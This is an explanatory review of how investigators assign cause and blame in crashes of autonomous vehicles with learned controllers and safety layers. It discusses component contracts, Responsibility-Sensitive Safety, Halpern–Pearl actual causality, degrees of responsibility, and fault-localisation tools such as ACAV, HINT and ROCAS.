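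One test of the method used a simplified model of a real problem with Alice, Caltech's entry in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles. Alice approached a junction where other cars were already waiting, and braked to give way. Braking tilted its lidar sensors towards the ground, so it briefly lost sight of the other cars. Once it stopped and the sensors levelled out, the software treated the cars as new arrivals and drove into the junction ahead of them. The model had perception, planning and tracking components, with hundreds of irrelevant guarantees added. The method found that perception had failed to report the cars after checking 50 of the 656 component-level statements, or 7.6%.

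That identifies the part that failed, but the verdict depends on how the engineers wrote the contract. In the model, perception's contract assumed only that visibility was not poor. If it had also assumed that the car was level, perception would have been IDLE, and the search would have moved on to whatever made the car brake so hard. Graebener and colleagues acknowledge that FAIL can mean either that the component failed or that its contract did not adequately describe the conditions in which it would operate, and a designer then has to work out which.

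The method has other limits. If two faults cancel out, no system-level guarantee fails, so the search never starts. If one component's fault breaks another's assumptions, investigators cannot tell whether the second component was also faulty, because its contract allows any behaviour once those assumptions are broken. The proof that the method finds the faulty component also holds only if the log is complete, including the messages between components.

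When several components have their own safety layers, a broken contract in one can trigger the safety layer in another. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes a small rover whose mission planner and navigation system each have an advanced controller and a baseline. When the battery runs low, the planner switches to its baseline, which sends the rover back to the last power station. This is safe only if navigation gets there within an energy budget, and only navigation's baseline guarantees that. So navigation must switch too, even if its advanced controller is working correctly. An investigator who read only the navigation log could mistake this switch for a navigation fault, so the log has to record which component triggered it.

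### From a broken contract to a cause

A component can break its contract without contributing to the harm. Gössler and Le Métayer (2015), in *A general framework for blaming in component-based systems*, test whether a breach contributed by asking what would have happened in a single recorded run if the component had behaved correctly. Gössler and Aştefănoaei (2014), in *Blaming in Component-Based Real-Time Systems*, adapt this approach to systems where timing matters. As with the wall layer, they start from the fact that the safety property holds if every component meets its specification, so a violation means that at least one component did not.

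In their example, three processes share a resource that only one may use at a time. P1 must take it within 1 time unit, P2 after 3 to 4 units, and P3 after at least 7. Each may hold it for at most 1 unit. In the recorded failure, P2 takes the resource at time 2, before P1 has released it, and P3 takes it at time 6. Both P2 and P3 are early, but no other process is using the resource when P3 takes it, so the analysis should blame only P2.

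The method has four steps:

1. Cut the suspect component's record at the point where it first broke its specification.
2. Work out how much of every other component's record could still have happened if the suspect had behaved correctly, and discard the rest.
3. Construct every possible continuation in which no new faults occur. Faults in the parts of the record that the suspect did not affect stay in.
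4. If the safety property holds in every continuation, the suspect's fault was a cause.

The second step is needed because components react to each other. In the example, moving only P2's access to a permitted time would leave the resource's record showing an access at the old time, so the log would describe a run that could never happen. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (2015) reports that Wang and colleagues found a case in which an earlier version of Gössler's work missed some causes because it did not fully capture how one component's behaviour affected another's. Later versions replace every part of the log that the fault might have affected.

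The method also works on the wall example. Suppose the sensor reads half a metre too far and the wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², although the supplier guaranteed 6 on any road. The car hits the wall at 11.5 m/s. Correcting the sensor alone would only have reduced the impact speed to 11.3 m/s, so the sensor error did not cause the collision. The braking shortfall did cause it, because the car would have stopped in time if the brakes had met the guarantee. In the earlier case of two small defects, correcting either one would have prevented the crash, so the method counts each as a cause.

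Gössler and Aştefănoaei also tested it on a model of a pacemaker with seven components. In a constructed failure, one component paced the upper chamber of the heart 200 milliseconds after the last beat of the lower chamber, when it should have waited at least 850. Another had failed to send a timing signal. Their tool took about 13 seconds to establish that the early pulse was a cause and about 5 to clear the component with the missing signal. These were models with complete specifications and logs. The researchers leave unlogged failures to future work, and say that the analysis should also account for how corrected behaviour would change the physical process, in this case the heart. One formula does that for a car and a wall, but for Molly, the girl on the crossing, it would take a model of how she would have moved if the car had slowed sooner.

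Learned components pose a problem for this approach. Gössler and Aştefănoaei prove that every cause, as they define it, includes at least one component that broke its specification. A network inside a safety layer often has no specification, because the layer is meant to let it propose anything. Such a network can therefore never be a cause on its own, even if it repeatedly steers toward a wall. To make it eligible for blame, designers would have to specify what it should have proposed, and they used learning because that was difficult. Structural-equation accounts of actual causality don't require a component to have broken a rule, but they need a model of how the system's variables depend on each other.

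### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Contracts can also apply between road users. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who all worked at the driving technology company Mobileye, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which defines in advance who is responsible for a collision. They point out that no car can guarantee it will never be in an accident, because a car hemmed in on a motorway cannot escape if another car drives into it. But a car can guarantee that it will not cause an accident, provided somebody defines what each driver may assume about the others.

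RSS puts numbers on the legal duty of care, the obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others. Its five informal rules are not to hit someone from behind, not to cut in recklessly, to treat right of way as something given and not taken, to be careful where visibility is limited, and to avoid an accident whenever that is possible without causing another. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the rule about hitting from behind becomes a minimum gap:

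d_min = max(0, v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max))

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst permitted case, in which the rear car accelerates at rate a throughout its response time and then brakes at only b_min, while the front car brakes at b_max. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

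*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) quotes one set of values from the literature, with ρ = 0.3 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². With these values, two cars travelling at 20 m/s need a minimum gap of 6.0 + 0.1 + 53.0 − 25.0 = 34.1 m.

The situation becomes dangerous when the gap falls below this distance. For the next 0.3 s, the rear car may do anything except accelerate harder than 2 m/s². It must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than 8 m/s². A car that doesn't respond as required is responsible for any collision that follows.

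An investigator with both cars' speeds and the gap between them could apply this rule directly. Suppose the cars are 34.1 m apart when the front car brakes at 8 m/s², and the rear car waits one second before braking at 4 m/s². The rear car hits the front car at 9.3 m/s and is responsible. Now suppose the rear car responds after 0.3 s as required, but the front car brakes at 10 m/s². The rear car still hits it, at 3.9 m/s, but the front car broke the rule. Both are rear-end collisions, so the investigator needs the braking record to determine which car was responsible.

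Similar reasoning applies when one car cuts in front of another. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the required response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If a car swerves into a lane just ahead of another, the sideways distance became unsafe last, so the swerving car had to stop moving sideways. It is responsible even if the other car hits it from behind. The other car must still take evasive action if it can do so without causing another accident, so a collision can mean that both cars broke the rules.

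RSS can also be part of a safety layer. In Hasuo's description, a simplex decision module checks the distance condition, and the baseline controller carries out the required response. After a crash, investigators then apply the same condition that triggers the layer on the road. But RSS only identifies which road user broke the rules. If the rear car braked too late, the fault could lie in its network, its layer or its brakes, and investigators would need the methods above to find out which.

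### Objections to defining blame in advance

Hasuo concludes from RSS that a vehicle is not responsible for an accident as long as it respects the principles, and presents this as a way to limit the uncertain liabilities that discourage manufacturers. A company that sells driving systems has an interest in such a rule. But RSS is Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' interpretation of the duty of care, and they write that standards of care change over time and that courts clarify them case by case. A court could decide that a car that followed every RSS formula still fell short of that duty.

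The answer also depends on the values used in the formula. If b_max is infinite, the formula treats every car ahead as stationary, and the gap in the example grows from 34.1 m to 59.1 m, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. If b_max is too low, real cars will brake harder than the rule assumes, and the proof will no longer apply. They say regulation should fix the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads. That gives everyone the same standard, but after a crash on a damp road the parties could still argue about which set of values applied.

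Others object that the rules are informal. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that RSS states its rules as equations of motion without formalising them in logic, so nobody can derive their consequences. It offers a version in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Hasuo argues that the following-distance rule satisfies the five principles, but concedes that his argument is not a rigorous theorem because the principles have no formal definition. He also warns of human error in handwritten safety proofs. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) answers part of this with a proof for the lengthwise direction in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about physical systems. It also includes monitors that test whether simulated cars move as the model assumes. An investigator therefore has much less reason to suspect the mathematics in the lengthwise part of RSS.

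Limited coverage is a bigger problem. Each rule needs a separate proof for its kind of traffic situation, and Hasuo describes the number of situations as huge. He replies that a safety layer can still protect a car in the situations the rules do cover, and that a rule stays proved, so the collection can only grow. This is a reasonable defence of RSS as a way of preventing accidents, but a weaker one of RSS as a way of assigning blame, because the hardest accidents to explain may well be the ones for which nobody has written a rule.

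Strict rules can also make a car drive badly. Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser argue in *When Engineering Meets Economics* that safety needs flexibility while accountability demands strict rules and traceability. Their example is a car that breaks a traffic law to avoid a crash. Hasuo accepts that the responses RSS requires can be harsh, and points to extensions that let a car follow more closely and still be safe, because it can swerve as well as brake. Each extension permits more manoeuvres, so investigators have more to check before they can conclude that a car failed to respond properly.

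Finally, the formula uses the car's perceived gap and speeds, which may be wrong. Hasuo names neural networks as a big source of such errors. He describes work on rules that tolerate them and on comparing different types of sensor. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent subsystems should be able to detect any object. This redundancy would also help investigators, because a car whose only sensor overestimates distances by 5 m can follow the car ahead too closely while its log shows a safe gap throughout.

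## How is the cause of a single failure calculated?

Actual causality is a formal account of what caused one particular event. Investigators use it to test whether the outcome would have changed if something had gone differently. The test does not require a violated specification, so they can also apply it to a learned controller's proposals.

The calculation starts with the but-for test, which courts also use. Under this test, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) illustrates two classic ways the test fails. In preemption, one cause acts before a backup can. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, so under the test Suzy's throw wrongly doesn't count as a cause. In overdetermination, two causes are present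 and each is enough on its own. Lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either would have burned the forest down, so under the test neither counts as a cause.

A safety layer is a deliberate backup, so a crash in a layered system can easily have one of these structures.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a definition in 2001 that handles both cases, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. It describes an event with variables and with structural equations, which say how each variable depends on the others. For the bottle, let ST and BT equal 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH equal 1 if their rocks hit the intact bottle, and BS equal 1 if it shatters. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the equations are:

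SH = ST

BH = BT ∧ ¬SH

BS = SH ∨ BH

To find out what would have happened if Suzy had not thrown, one sets ST to 0 and solves the other equations again. In the 2015 version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if three conditions hold:

- AC1: X = x and φ both happened.
- AC2: There is a different value x′, and a set W of other variables, such that φ would not have happened if X had been x′ while W kept its actual values w. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ, where M is the model and u the background circumstances.
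- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets the other two conditions. This stops "dropping a cigarette and sneezing" from counting as the cause of a fire.

If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause. Freezing the variables in W at their actual values can identify further causes. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so BH was 0. If BH stays at 0 and Suzy does not throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. No such freezing makes Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock shatters the bottle whatever he does. In the forest example, no freezing makes the lightning or the match decisive alone. However, X can contain several variables, and the lightning and the match together are a cause, with each as a part of it.

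### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Under the definition, an event either is a cause or is not. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the event. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, any one of the six supporters could have reversed the result by switching their vote, so k is 0 and each has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes would have to change before any one vote could reverse the result, so each supporter has degree 1/6. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

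Each degree measures how close an event came to being decisive. Several events can be decisive at once, so the degrees need not add up to 1. They add up to 6 in the close election and to 11/6 in the landslide. A court that wanted to split damages between a network's supplier and a layer's supplier would need another rule.

Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame separately from the degree of responsibility, as the average degree of responsibility over the situations that someone considered possible before acting. Suppose a carmaker releases a network that does not brake for walls, and believes there is a 10% chance that the safety layer will miss a wall too. The carmaker's degree of blame for the resulting collision is 0.1. If it should have known from its own tests that the chance was 50%, a lawyer could argue for 0.5. The definition deliberately leaves out the company's intentions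 and the alternatives open to it, so neither number is a moral judgment.

### A network and its layer

Four simplified crashes show how the calculation works in a layered system. In each, H equals 1 if the harm occurs.

| What happened | Equation | Network's degree | Layer's degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network holds its speed towards a wall (P) and the layer misses the wall (M) | H = P ∧ M | 1 | 1 |
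| The network (N) and the layer (L) both brake hard on a clear road, and a van hits the car from behind | H = N ∨ L | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The layer brakes first and cuts off the network, which would also have braked | H = R_L ∨ R_N | 0 | 1 |
| The network's proposal (P) makes the layer brake for a wall, but its braking falls short (F) | H = P ∧ F | 1 | 1 |

When harm requires both an unsafe proposal and a layer that misses it, each is a but-for cause. Another safeguard that also missed the wall would be a third cause with degree 1. A high degree therefore shows only that fixing that component would have been enough to prevent the harm, not that it was the worst component.

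On the clear road, the brakes respond to the stronger of two demands, which arrive together. If either were removed, the other would still trigger the braking, so neither is a but-for cause. Removing the other is the one change needed to make each demand decisive, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

Suppose that only one controller can reach the brakes. The layer registers an obstacle that is not there and brakes, and a moment later the network, which is cut off, also proposes braking. Let R_L be 1 if the layer's demand reached the brakes and R_N be 1 if the network's did, so that R_L = L and R_N = N ∧ ¬R_L. This matches the bottle example, with the layer as Suzy and the network as Billy. Because R_N was 0, an investigator can hold it at 0, and then the collision depends on the layer. The network's proposal was preempted and has degree 0. The layer's degree is 1, or 1/2 if the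 investigator thinks it unreasonable to suppose that the network would still be cut off if the layer had not braked. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same choice for Suzy.

The boundary record is useful here because it contains R_L and R_N, which indicate which command reached the brakes. An investigator who knew only that both controllers had proposed braking would treat the case as overdetermined and give each a degree of responsibility of 1/2. With the record, the investigator can rule out the network's proposal as a cause.

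Extra variables can also mislead. Halpern adds one variable to the forest fire, "the match burned the forest without lightning", and the lightning becomes the only cause. On the clear road, where both demands worked the brakes, a carmaker could do the same by adding a variable for "the network braked without the layer". The layer would become the only cause and the network would no longer count as one, although nothing about the crash had changed. Halpern regards this sensitivity as a strength because analysts show what they care about through the variables they choose. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), he writes that there is not necessarily a "right" model, and that his definition lets people argue instead about which model describes the world better. That is a reasonable thing to argue about, but the parties to a lawsuit could accept the same log and the same definition and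 still disagree about the cause.

Even if the layer was in control at the moment of impact, it did not necessarily preempt the network as a cause. In the wet-road crash at the wall, the network's proposals triggered the fallback, so they remain a but-for cause. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* reports that in 30 unsuccessful test episodes with randomised faults, the fallback activated every time but was not enough to prevent failure. To classify such a failure, investigators need to know what made the layer take over, so the record's reason column matters as much as the commands.

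When defects differ in size, the formal analysis can also fail to count the smaller one as a cause. Halpern describes two companies that pollute a river, one with 100 kg and the other with 60 kg, when 80 kg is enough to kill the fish. Formally, only the larger polluter is a cause, although the law would typically want to count the smaller one as contributing. The half-metre sensor error on the wet road is like the smaller polluter, since the sensor was faulty but its error is not formally a cause.

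### Explaining crashes without opening the network

Researchers at King's College London and Rice University, including Chockler, have applied these definitions to a car driven by a neural network in a simulator called LiteRacer (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026, *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*). The network receives lidar images and has to get the car to the end of a track without hitting any of the round obstacles. Its commands go directly to the car.

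The method gives each obstacle a variable that equals 1 if the obstacle is present and 0 if the analyst removes it. It then reruns the crash with different obstacles masked out. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track.

Two rules prevent wrong answers. An explanation may include only obstacles the car observed before it crashed. The rerun must also end in the same type of failure, here hitting the same obstacle. Without the second rule, a run in which the car avoided the original obstacle and crashed further along would count as a reproduction.

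The researchers explained 32 crashes on tracks with 6 to 15 obstacles. The median explanation contained only two or three obstacles. Testing every combination took a median of 64 simulation runs with 6 obstacles and 1,152 with 15. A second method estimated each obstacle's degree of responsibility from 200 random runs, then tried the highest-ranked obstacles first. It found explanations of the same minimal size. It needed only 399 runs with 15 obstacles, but with 6 it needed 237, far more than testing every combination.

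*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) defines a necessary explanation as a minimal set of obstacles whose removal from the full scene would have avoided the crash. This set can differ from the obstacles that are enough to reproduce the crash. In the paper's example, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, but so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 doesn't prevent the crash, because 1, 5 and 6 remain. Removing 1 and 3 together does prevent it, although those two could not have produced it alone. An engineer can look for more examples of the failure by keeping 3, 5 and 6 and varying everything else, or look at 1 and 3 to see what would have prevented it.

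Removing the obstacle that the car hit always prevents that crash, so the researchers kept it in place during their tests. Without this precaution, an investigator could conclude only that the car hit Molly because she was on the crossing.

They tested the method on 1,500 crashes in LiteRacer and a more realistic simulator, MetaDrive, with 15 to 19 obstacles in each scene. Ranking by responsibility reduced the average number of runs in every setting, from 447 to 97 in one but only from 340 to 324 in another. They then used necessary explanations to find a similar scene in which the car did not crash. In LiteRacer, necessary explanations and random changes to the scene both avoided the crash every time, but necessary explanations mostly needed smaller changes. On one narrow track with 19 obstacles, the average change was 0.42, against 1.03 for random search. In MetaDrive, necessary explanations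 avoided the crash more often than either rival method, but not every time.

Removing an obstacle is a crude intervention, because moving it slightly might have been enough to avoid the failure. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) lets obstacles move and replaces the count of changes with a distance. An obstacle's degree of responsibility becomes 1/(1 + d), where d is the size of the smallest change that avoids the failure and involves that obstacle. In one crash, removing any one of five obstacles would have been enough, so all five had degree 1 under the older measure. The new measure, estimated from 200 samples, gave them 0.36, 0.38, 0.55, 0.66 and 0.90. The three obstacles that formed the sufficient explanation had the highest scores. Across another 1,500 crashes, the new ranking needed fewer runs to find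 explanations than the old one.

None of this work needs a safety layer or a view inside the controller, which weakens the claim that only a structured system allows a rigorous causal analysis. But the explanations identify causes only in the surroundings. For Molly's crash, a method like this might establish that the collision required a parked van as well as Molly. It would not show whether the network failed to detect her or detected her but predicted her movements badly. The method also assumes that the same scene always produces the same run, and the experiments used stationary obstacles, but neither condition holds when a child is walking across a street.

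### Treating behaviour as the cause

*Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2023) applies the definition to the controller's behaviour, again without examining its weights. It tests whether the crash or other failure would still have happened if the controller had responded differently to certain inputs.

Their example is a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to reach the top of a hill within 110 time steps. The network controlling it failed. The researchers divided all possible positions and speeds into 252 cells and the network's output into 20 levels, then followed three steps:

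1. Replace the network's responses with random ones until a version succeeds.
2. Move each changed response back towards the original, and keep the move if the car still succeeds.
3. Stop when no further response can move back without the failure returning. The remaining differences are the cause, and the altered controller is a repair.

In one analysis, the cause was the network's behaviour in 153 of the 252 cells. This identifies the network as the part that failed, and it requires a specification only for the car, not for the network. However, the cause covers 61% of the cells, so it does not narrow down the fault very far. Moving the responses back took about two and a half hours with the basic method and 83 minutes with a faster one, nearly all of it spent running the simulator.

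The method can also suggest that the controller did not cause the failure. If 3,838 random alternatives fail in a row, Lu and colleagues conclude with 95% confidence that at most one alternative in a thousand would succeed, and that the cause probably lies elsewhere, perhaps in the environment or another component. This evidence is weak because, as they acknowledge, a tiny fraction of an enormous number of alternatives can still be a lot of controllers. Random sampling would also be unlikely to find a controller that drives competently.

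The repair covers only one starting position and may cause failures from others. Lu, Cleaveland and Sokolsky (2023) address this in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* with a search that protects the starting positions from which the controller already succeeds. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses failed checks of which states the machine could reach to generate small patches automatically. A successful patch shows that different behaviour would have prevented the failure, but not why training produced the original behaviour.

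### What a layer contributes to the calculation

A layer gives investigators variables that they can read and change. "The layer missed the wall" is much easier to reason about than the network's responses in 153 cells. If every command passes through the layer, investigators may also be able to split the analysis in two, asking first what led to the proposal and then what the final command did. *Causality and Decision-making* (2025) demonstrates this kind of split on a small model of a software service. All observable events between the model's two halves pass through a logging component, so the analysis can divide the system there and still trace a user-facing error to a database fault. The split requires that the network have no other way to affect the outcome, but in Synergistic Simplex it has one, because the layer uses the network's lane estimates. In any moving car, each command also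 changes what the sensors register next.

Because the network's proposal is logged, investigators can also replay the failure without the override to find out whether the network would have done better or worse. For a single step, the log may be enough, because it can include the safety layer's prediction of where the proposal would have led. After the layer brakes, though, the network is responding to a slower car, so its later proposals don't show what it would have done without the override.

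Experiments with a learned robot controller show how much the override can alter a run. *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares runs in which a safety filter was active with runs in which it only observed. The active filter made 80 corrections in 300 steps, and the combined system behaved like the filter and lost the progress the controller had learned to make. In observe-only mode, the filter flagged 33 of 180 steps. An investigator who had only the log from the active filter could not have reconstructed the observe-only run.

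*Programs as Actual Causes* (2015) points out that methods that work from logs and treat components as black boxes cannot generate runs in which those components interact differently. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* avoids this problem by executing the programs again with the suspect parts replaced. To do this after a car crash, investigators would need a saved copy of the network and the layer, and a simulator that reproduces the road, the tyres, the sensors and the people nearby. The layer cannot supply that simulator, because its equations describe only the hazard it guards against. A layer built to avoid walls, for example, has no equation for how a van driver reacts to sudden braking.

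A layer also doesn't make the computation easy. Halpern proves that deciding whether one variable's value is a cause is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast for every model. Five seconds of driving with ten checks a second produces 50 proposals, and testing every combination would take 2⁵⁰ runs, or about a quadrillion. Investigators can shrink the problem by treating a series of proposals as a single event, such as "the network did not brake". But that is a choice of variables too, and a supplier whose network had proposed braking in three of the 50 steps would have reason to object to it.

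## Do structured systems get more accurate diagnoses in tests?

No published experiment seems to have compared how accurately people diagnose the failures of the same learned controller with and without a safety layer. Such an experiment would be hard to design. Researchers would need crashes with known causes, probably from faults they had planted themselves, and would have to give investigators the records from each version without revealing those causes. The layer would also prevent some crashes, and the remaining ones would include a larger share of sensor, brake and layer failures. A difference in accuracy might therefore only mean that one set of crashes was harder to explain.

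The closest evidence is about modular versus end-to-end designs. Even that comparison is indirect, because researchers have tested the two designs with different tools, failures and standards for a correct answer.

### Following a fault through the messages

Programmers can often find a bug by comparing the code that ran in failed tests with the code that ran in successful ones. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) explains why this works poorly for driving software. Most modules run on every drive, so much the same code runs whether or not the car crashes. The software also rarely halts where the fault is, and a small error early in the pipeline may only become visible several modules later. Diagnostic tools for modular systems therefore examine the messages that pass between modules.

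Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *ACAV*, built an early tool of this kind for Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. ACAV first trims the recording, which in tests removed 62% of the frames and kept 94% of the critical ones. It then compares the car's planned speed with the paths that other road users actually took, and runs a fixed series of checks:

1. Did the car class the other vehicle as one it could ignore?
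2. If not, did it predict that vehicle's path wrongly?
3. If the prediction was right, did it make an unsafe decision, such as overtaking at a junction?
4. If the decision was reasonable, did it plan an unsafe speed?
5. If the plan was safe, did the car fail to follow it, for example because it skidded?

ACAV found at least one causal event in 103 of 110 simulated crashes, but this doesn't show that it identified the cause of each crash. It reported 264 events across those 103 crashes. Loss of control appeared in all 103 because every crash happened in rain or snow, so it didn't help distinguish one crash from another.

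Sun and colleagues then tested whether ACAV could pick out a main cause. They planted eight faults in Apollo's code, one of which made the car overtake any vehicle nearby, and collected 1,206 crashes. They treated an event as the main cause if it lasted much longer than the others. By this rule, ACAV was right in 96% of the crashes caused by prediction faults and 86% of those caused by planning faults. Duration is a crude guide to causation, though, because a brief error just before impact can matter more than a long one that the car still had time to correct.

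ACAV also depends on what the modules publish. When Sun and colleagues applied it to Autoware, another open-source modular system, the messages had no fields for the priority the car gave each vehicle or for its decision to overtake or yield. They used default values instead, and ACAV could no longer find errors of either kind. Splitting the software into modules therefore helps an investigator only if the messages contain the decision that went wrong.

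Other methods intervene instead of only reading the record. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) uses simulation to test what would have happened if a component had behaved differently. On a benchmark of real bugs from open-source driving software, it reports perfect accuracy in identifying both the component and the message responsible. According to the later mapping study, however, it is still difficult to tie a failure to one module's output at a specific moment.

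*SETA* (2026) uses statistics to diagnose failures in systems that chain several AI components. It alters the input, for example by changing the lighting, and checks whether each component's output still follows rules for how it should respond. It then adds up the deviations across the many tests in which the whole system failed. In one example, errors in locating a track led to errors in detecting objects. The method can identify the component where failures most often begin, but an investigator of a single crash needs to know whether that crash began there.

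### HINT and its nine real bugs

*Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses language models for much of this work. Its tool, HINT, proposes suspect modules and checks each one against the recorded messages and a reconstruction of the traffic. It must determine whether an odd output started the trouble, passed on an earlier error, compensated for one, or was incidental. It then compares the suspect module's documented requirements with what its code does.

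One real Apollo bug left the car waiting behind a nearly stationary vehicle that it had room to overtake. The prediction module had wrongly forecast that the vehicle would get in the way. Identifying that module narrowed the search, but only to more than 29,000 lines of code. The fault was in a filter that threw out valid predicted paths, so later steps had to choose from an incomplete set.

The test covered 72 failures, 63 with planted faults and nine with real bugs from Apollo's history. HINT identified the right module for eight of the nine real bugs. With so few cases, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to nearly 100%. Without being told the module, HINT ranked the faulty class, a unit of code, among its top five candidates for seven of the nine. Claude Code, a general coding agent given the failure record, the design documents and the code, did so for five.

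A simpler method that flagged any module whose output broke a rule for that module did worse than HINT, because a healthy module can also produce abnormal output when it receives bad input. Contracts address this problem by checking a component's assumptions before blaming it. HINT also needed information about what was happening on the road, in addition to readable module messages. When Zheng, Li and colleagues removed the reconstruction of the traffic scene and left only the numerical traces and the results of automatic rule checks, HINT identified the right module for only three of the nine bugs, and half of its attempts ran out of time.

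The test conditions were also favourable. Each failure appeared within five seconds of the behaviour that triggered it, and HINT is built on the assumption that one module is mainly at fault. None of the faults was in perception, so the results are weak evidence about a crash like Molly's if the car failed to detect her. The planted faults were mistakes in written code, such as reversed conditions, missing safety checks and wrong thresholds. HINT can find such a mistake because documentation and code both describe the behaviour. If a network has learned to respond badly to a certain kind of scene, there is no faulty line of code to find. HINT's score is therefore evidence about diagnosing the hand-written parts of a modular system, but the argument for safety layers is mostly about the learned parts.

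### The case of the red truck

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes a failure that a learned part and a written rule both contributed to. It involves LAV, a modular research system that won a 2021 driving competition in the CARLA simulator. LAV's car stops unexpectedly in a roundabout, where a vehicle behind could run into it. There is a red truck ahead but no red light.

One of LAV's networks looks at a telephoto camera image and estimates the probability that the car should brake. The estimate is normally close to zero when there is no red light, but the truck looked enough like one from this angle to keep the estimate around 0.2. A line of ordinary code applies the brakes whenever the estimate exceeds 0.1, so the car stopped. Like a safety layer, that line is a fixed, readable rule between a network and the brakes, but it is not a full safety layer because it does not check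 the network's output against anything else.

ROCAS analysed the stop in four steps:

1. It rebuilt the event in a simulator from the recorded positions of the car and the vehicles around it.
2. It searched for the smallest change to the surroundings that would prevent the stop. Removing the truck was enough.
3. It compared the messages from the failed run and the successful one, and looked for the module whose messages diverged first and led to the change in the controls. This was perception.
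4. It searched for the smallest change to that module's settings that would prevent the stop, while keeping the car's earlier driving almost the same. Without that condition, the search could "prevent" any accident by keeping the car parked.

The last step returned the braking threshold. This answer is correct but incomplete, as the changes below show. The first three are Feng and colleagues' examples, and the fourth follows from LAV's code.

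| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the red truck | The car drives on |
| Raise the maximum speed setting from 35 to 50 km/h | The car still stops |
| Raise the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 | The car drives on |
| Lower the network's estimate for the truck from 0.2 to nearly zero | The car would drive on |

Under the but-for test, the truck, the threshold and the network's estimate are all causes. ROCAS could identify the truck and the threshold because it can vary the surroundings and the settings, but it has no setting for the network's estimate. The third step led to the perception module, which contains the network, but the final answer was a number in a line of code.

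Whether the threshold was at fault depends on what its designers intended. If they chose 0.1 so that the car would stop even for a doubtful red light, the threshold worked correctly and the error was in the network's estimate. If they wanted the car to stop only for a probable red light, the threshold was too low.

Raising the threshold to 0.5 also means that this rule would no longer stop the car for a real red light that the network rated at 0.4. In another type of accident, LAV braked for the wrong traffic light, and ROCAS raised the same threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Feng and colleagues tested their changed settings on 200 slightly altered versions of the original runs, and each did better than the setting it replaced. But variations on a false alarm are a weak test of whether the car would still stop when it should. Feng and colleagues say that ROCAS can help tune a setting but not fix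 it, and that to understand the accident, a person still has to examine how the software uses the setting.

### Why a search among settings finds a setting

Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types, in Apollo and LAV. ROCAS found a setting to change for ten of the types, which account for 137 of the accidents. Apollo has 1,114 settings, and narrowing the search to one module cut the number to examine by about 86% on average. Searching all the modules produced no answer within 12 hours.

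That last comparison is good evidence that modular structure helps, because it keeps the driving software the same and varies only whether the tool uses the module messages to narrow its search. But it measures whether the search finishes in a reasonable time, not whether the diagnosis is more accurate.

Sometimes a setting explains an accident well. In 37 of the accidents, Apollo misclassified a slowly moving car as stationary. In the worked example, the car was moving at 0.98 m/s, just below Apollo's 0.99 m/s cut-off for stationary objects. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 m/s prevented the collision, and an engineer can see why without examining a network.

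The last step of ROCAS can only return settings. The scoring could not reveal this bias because the answer key was also limited to settings. Feng and colleagues used accidents whose causes earlier research had confirmed, and counted an answer as correct if it named the same faulty setting.

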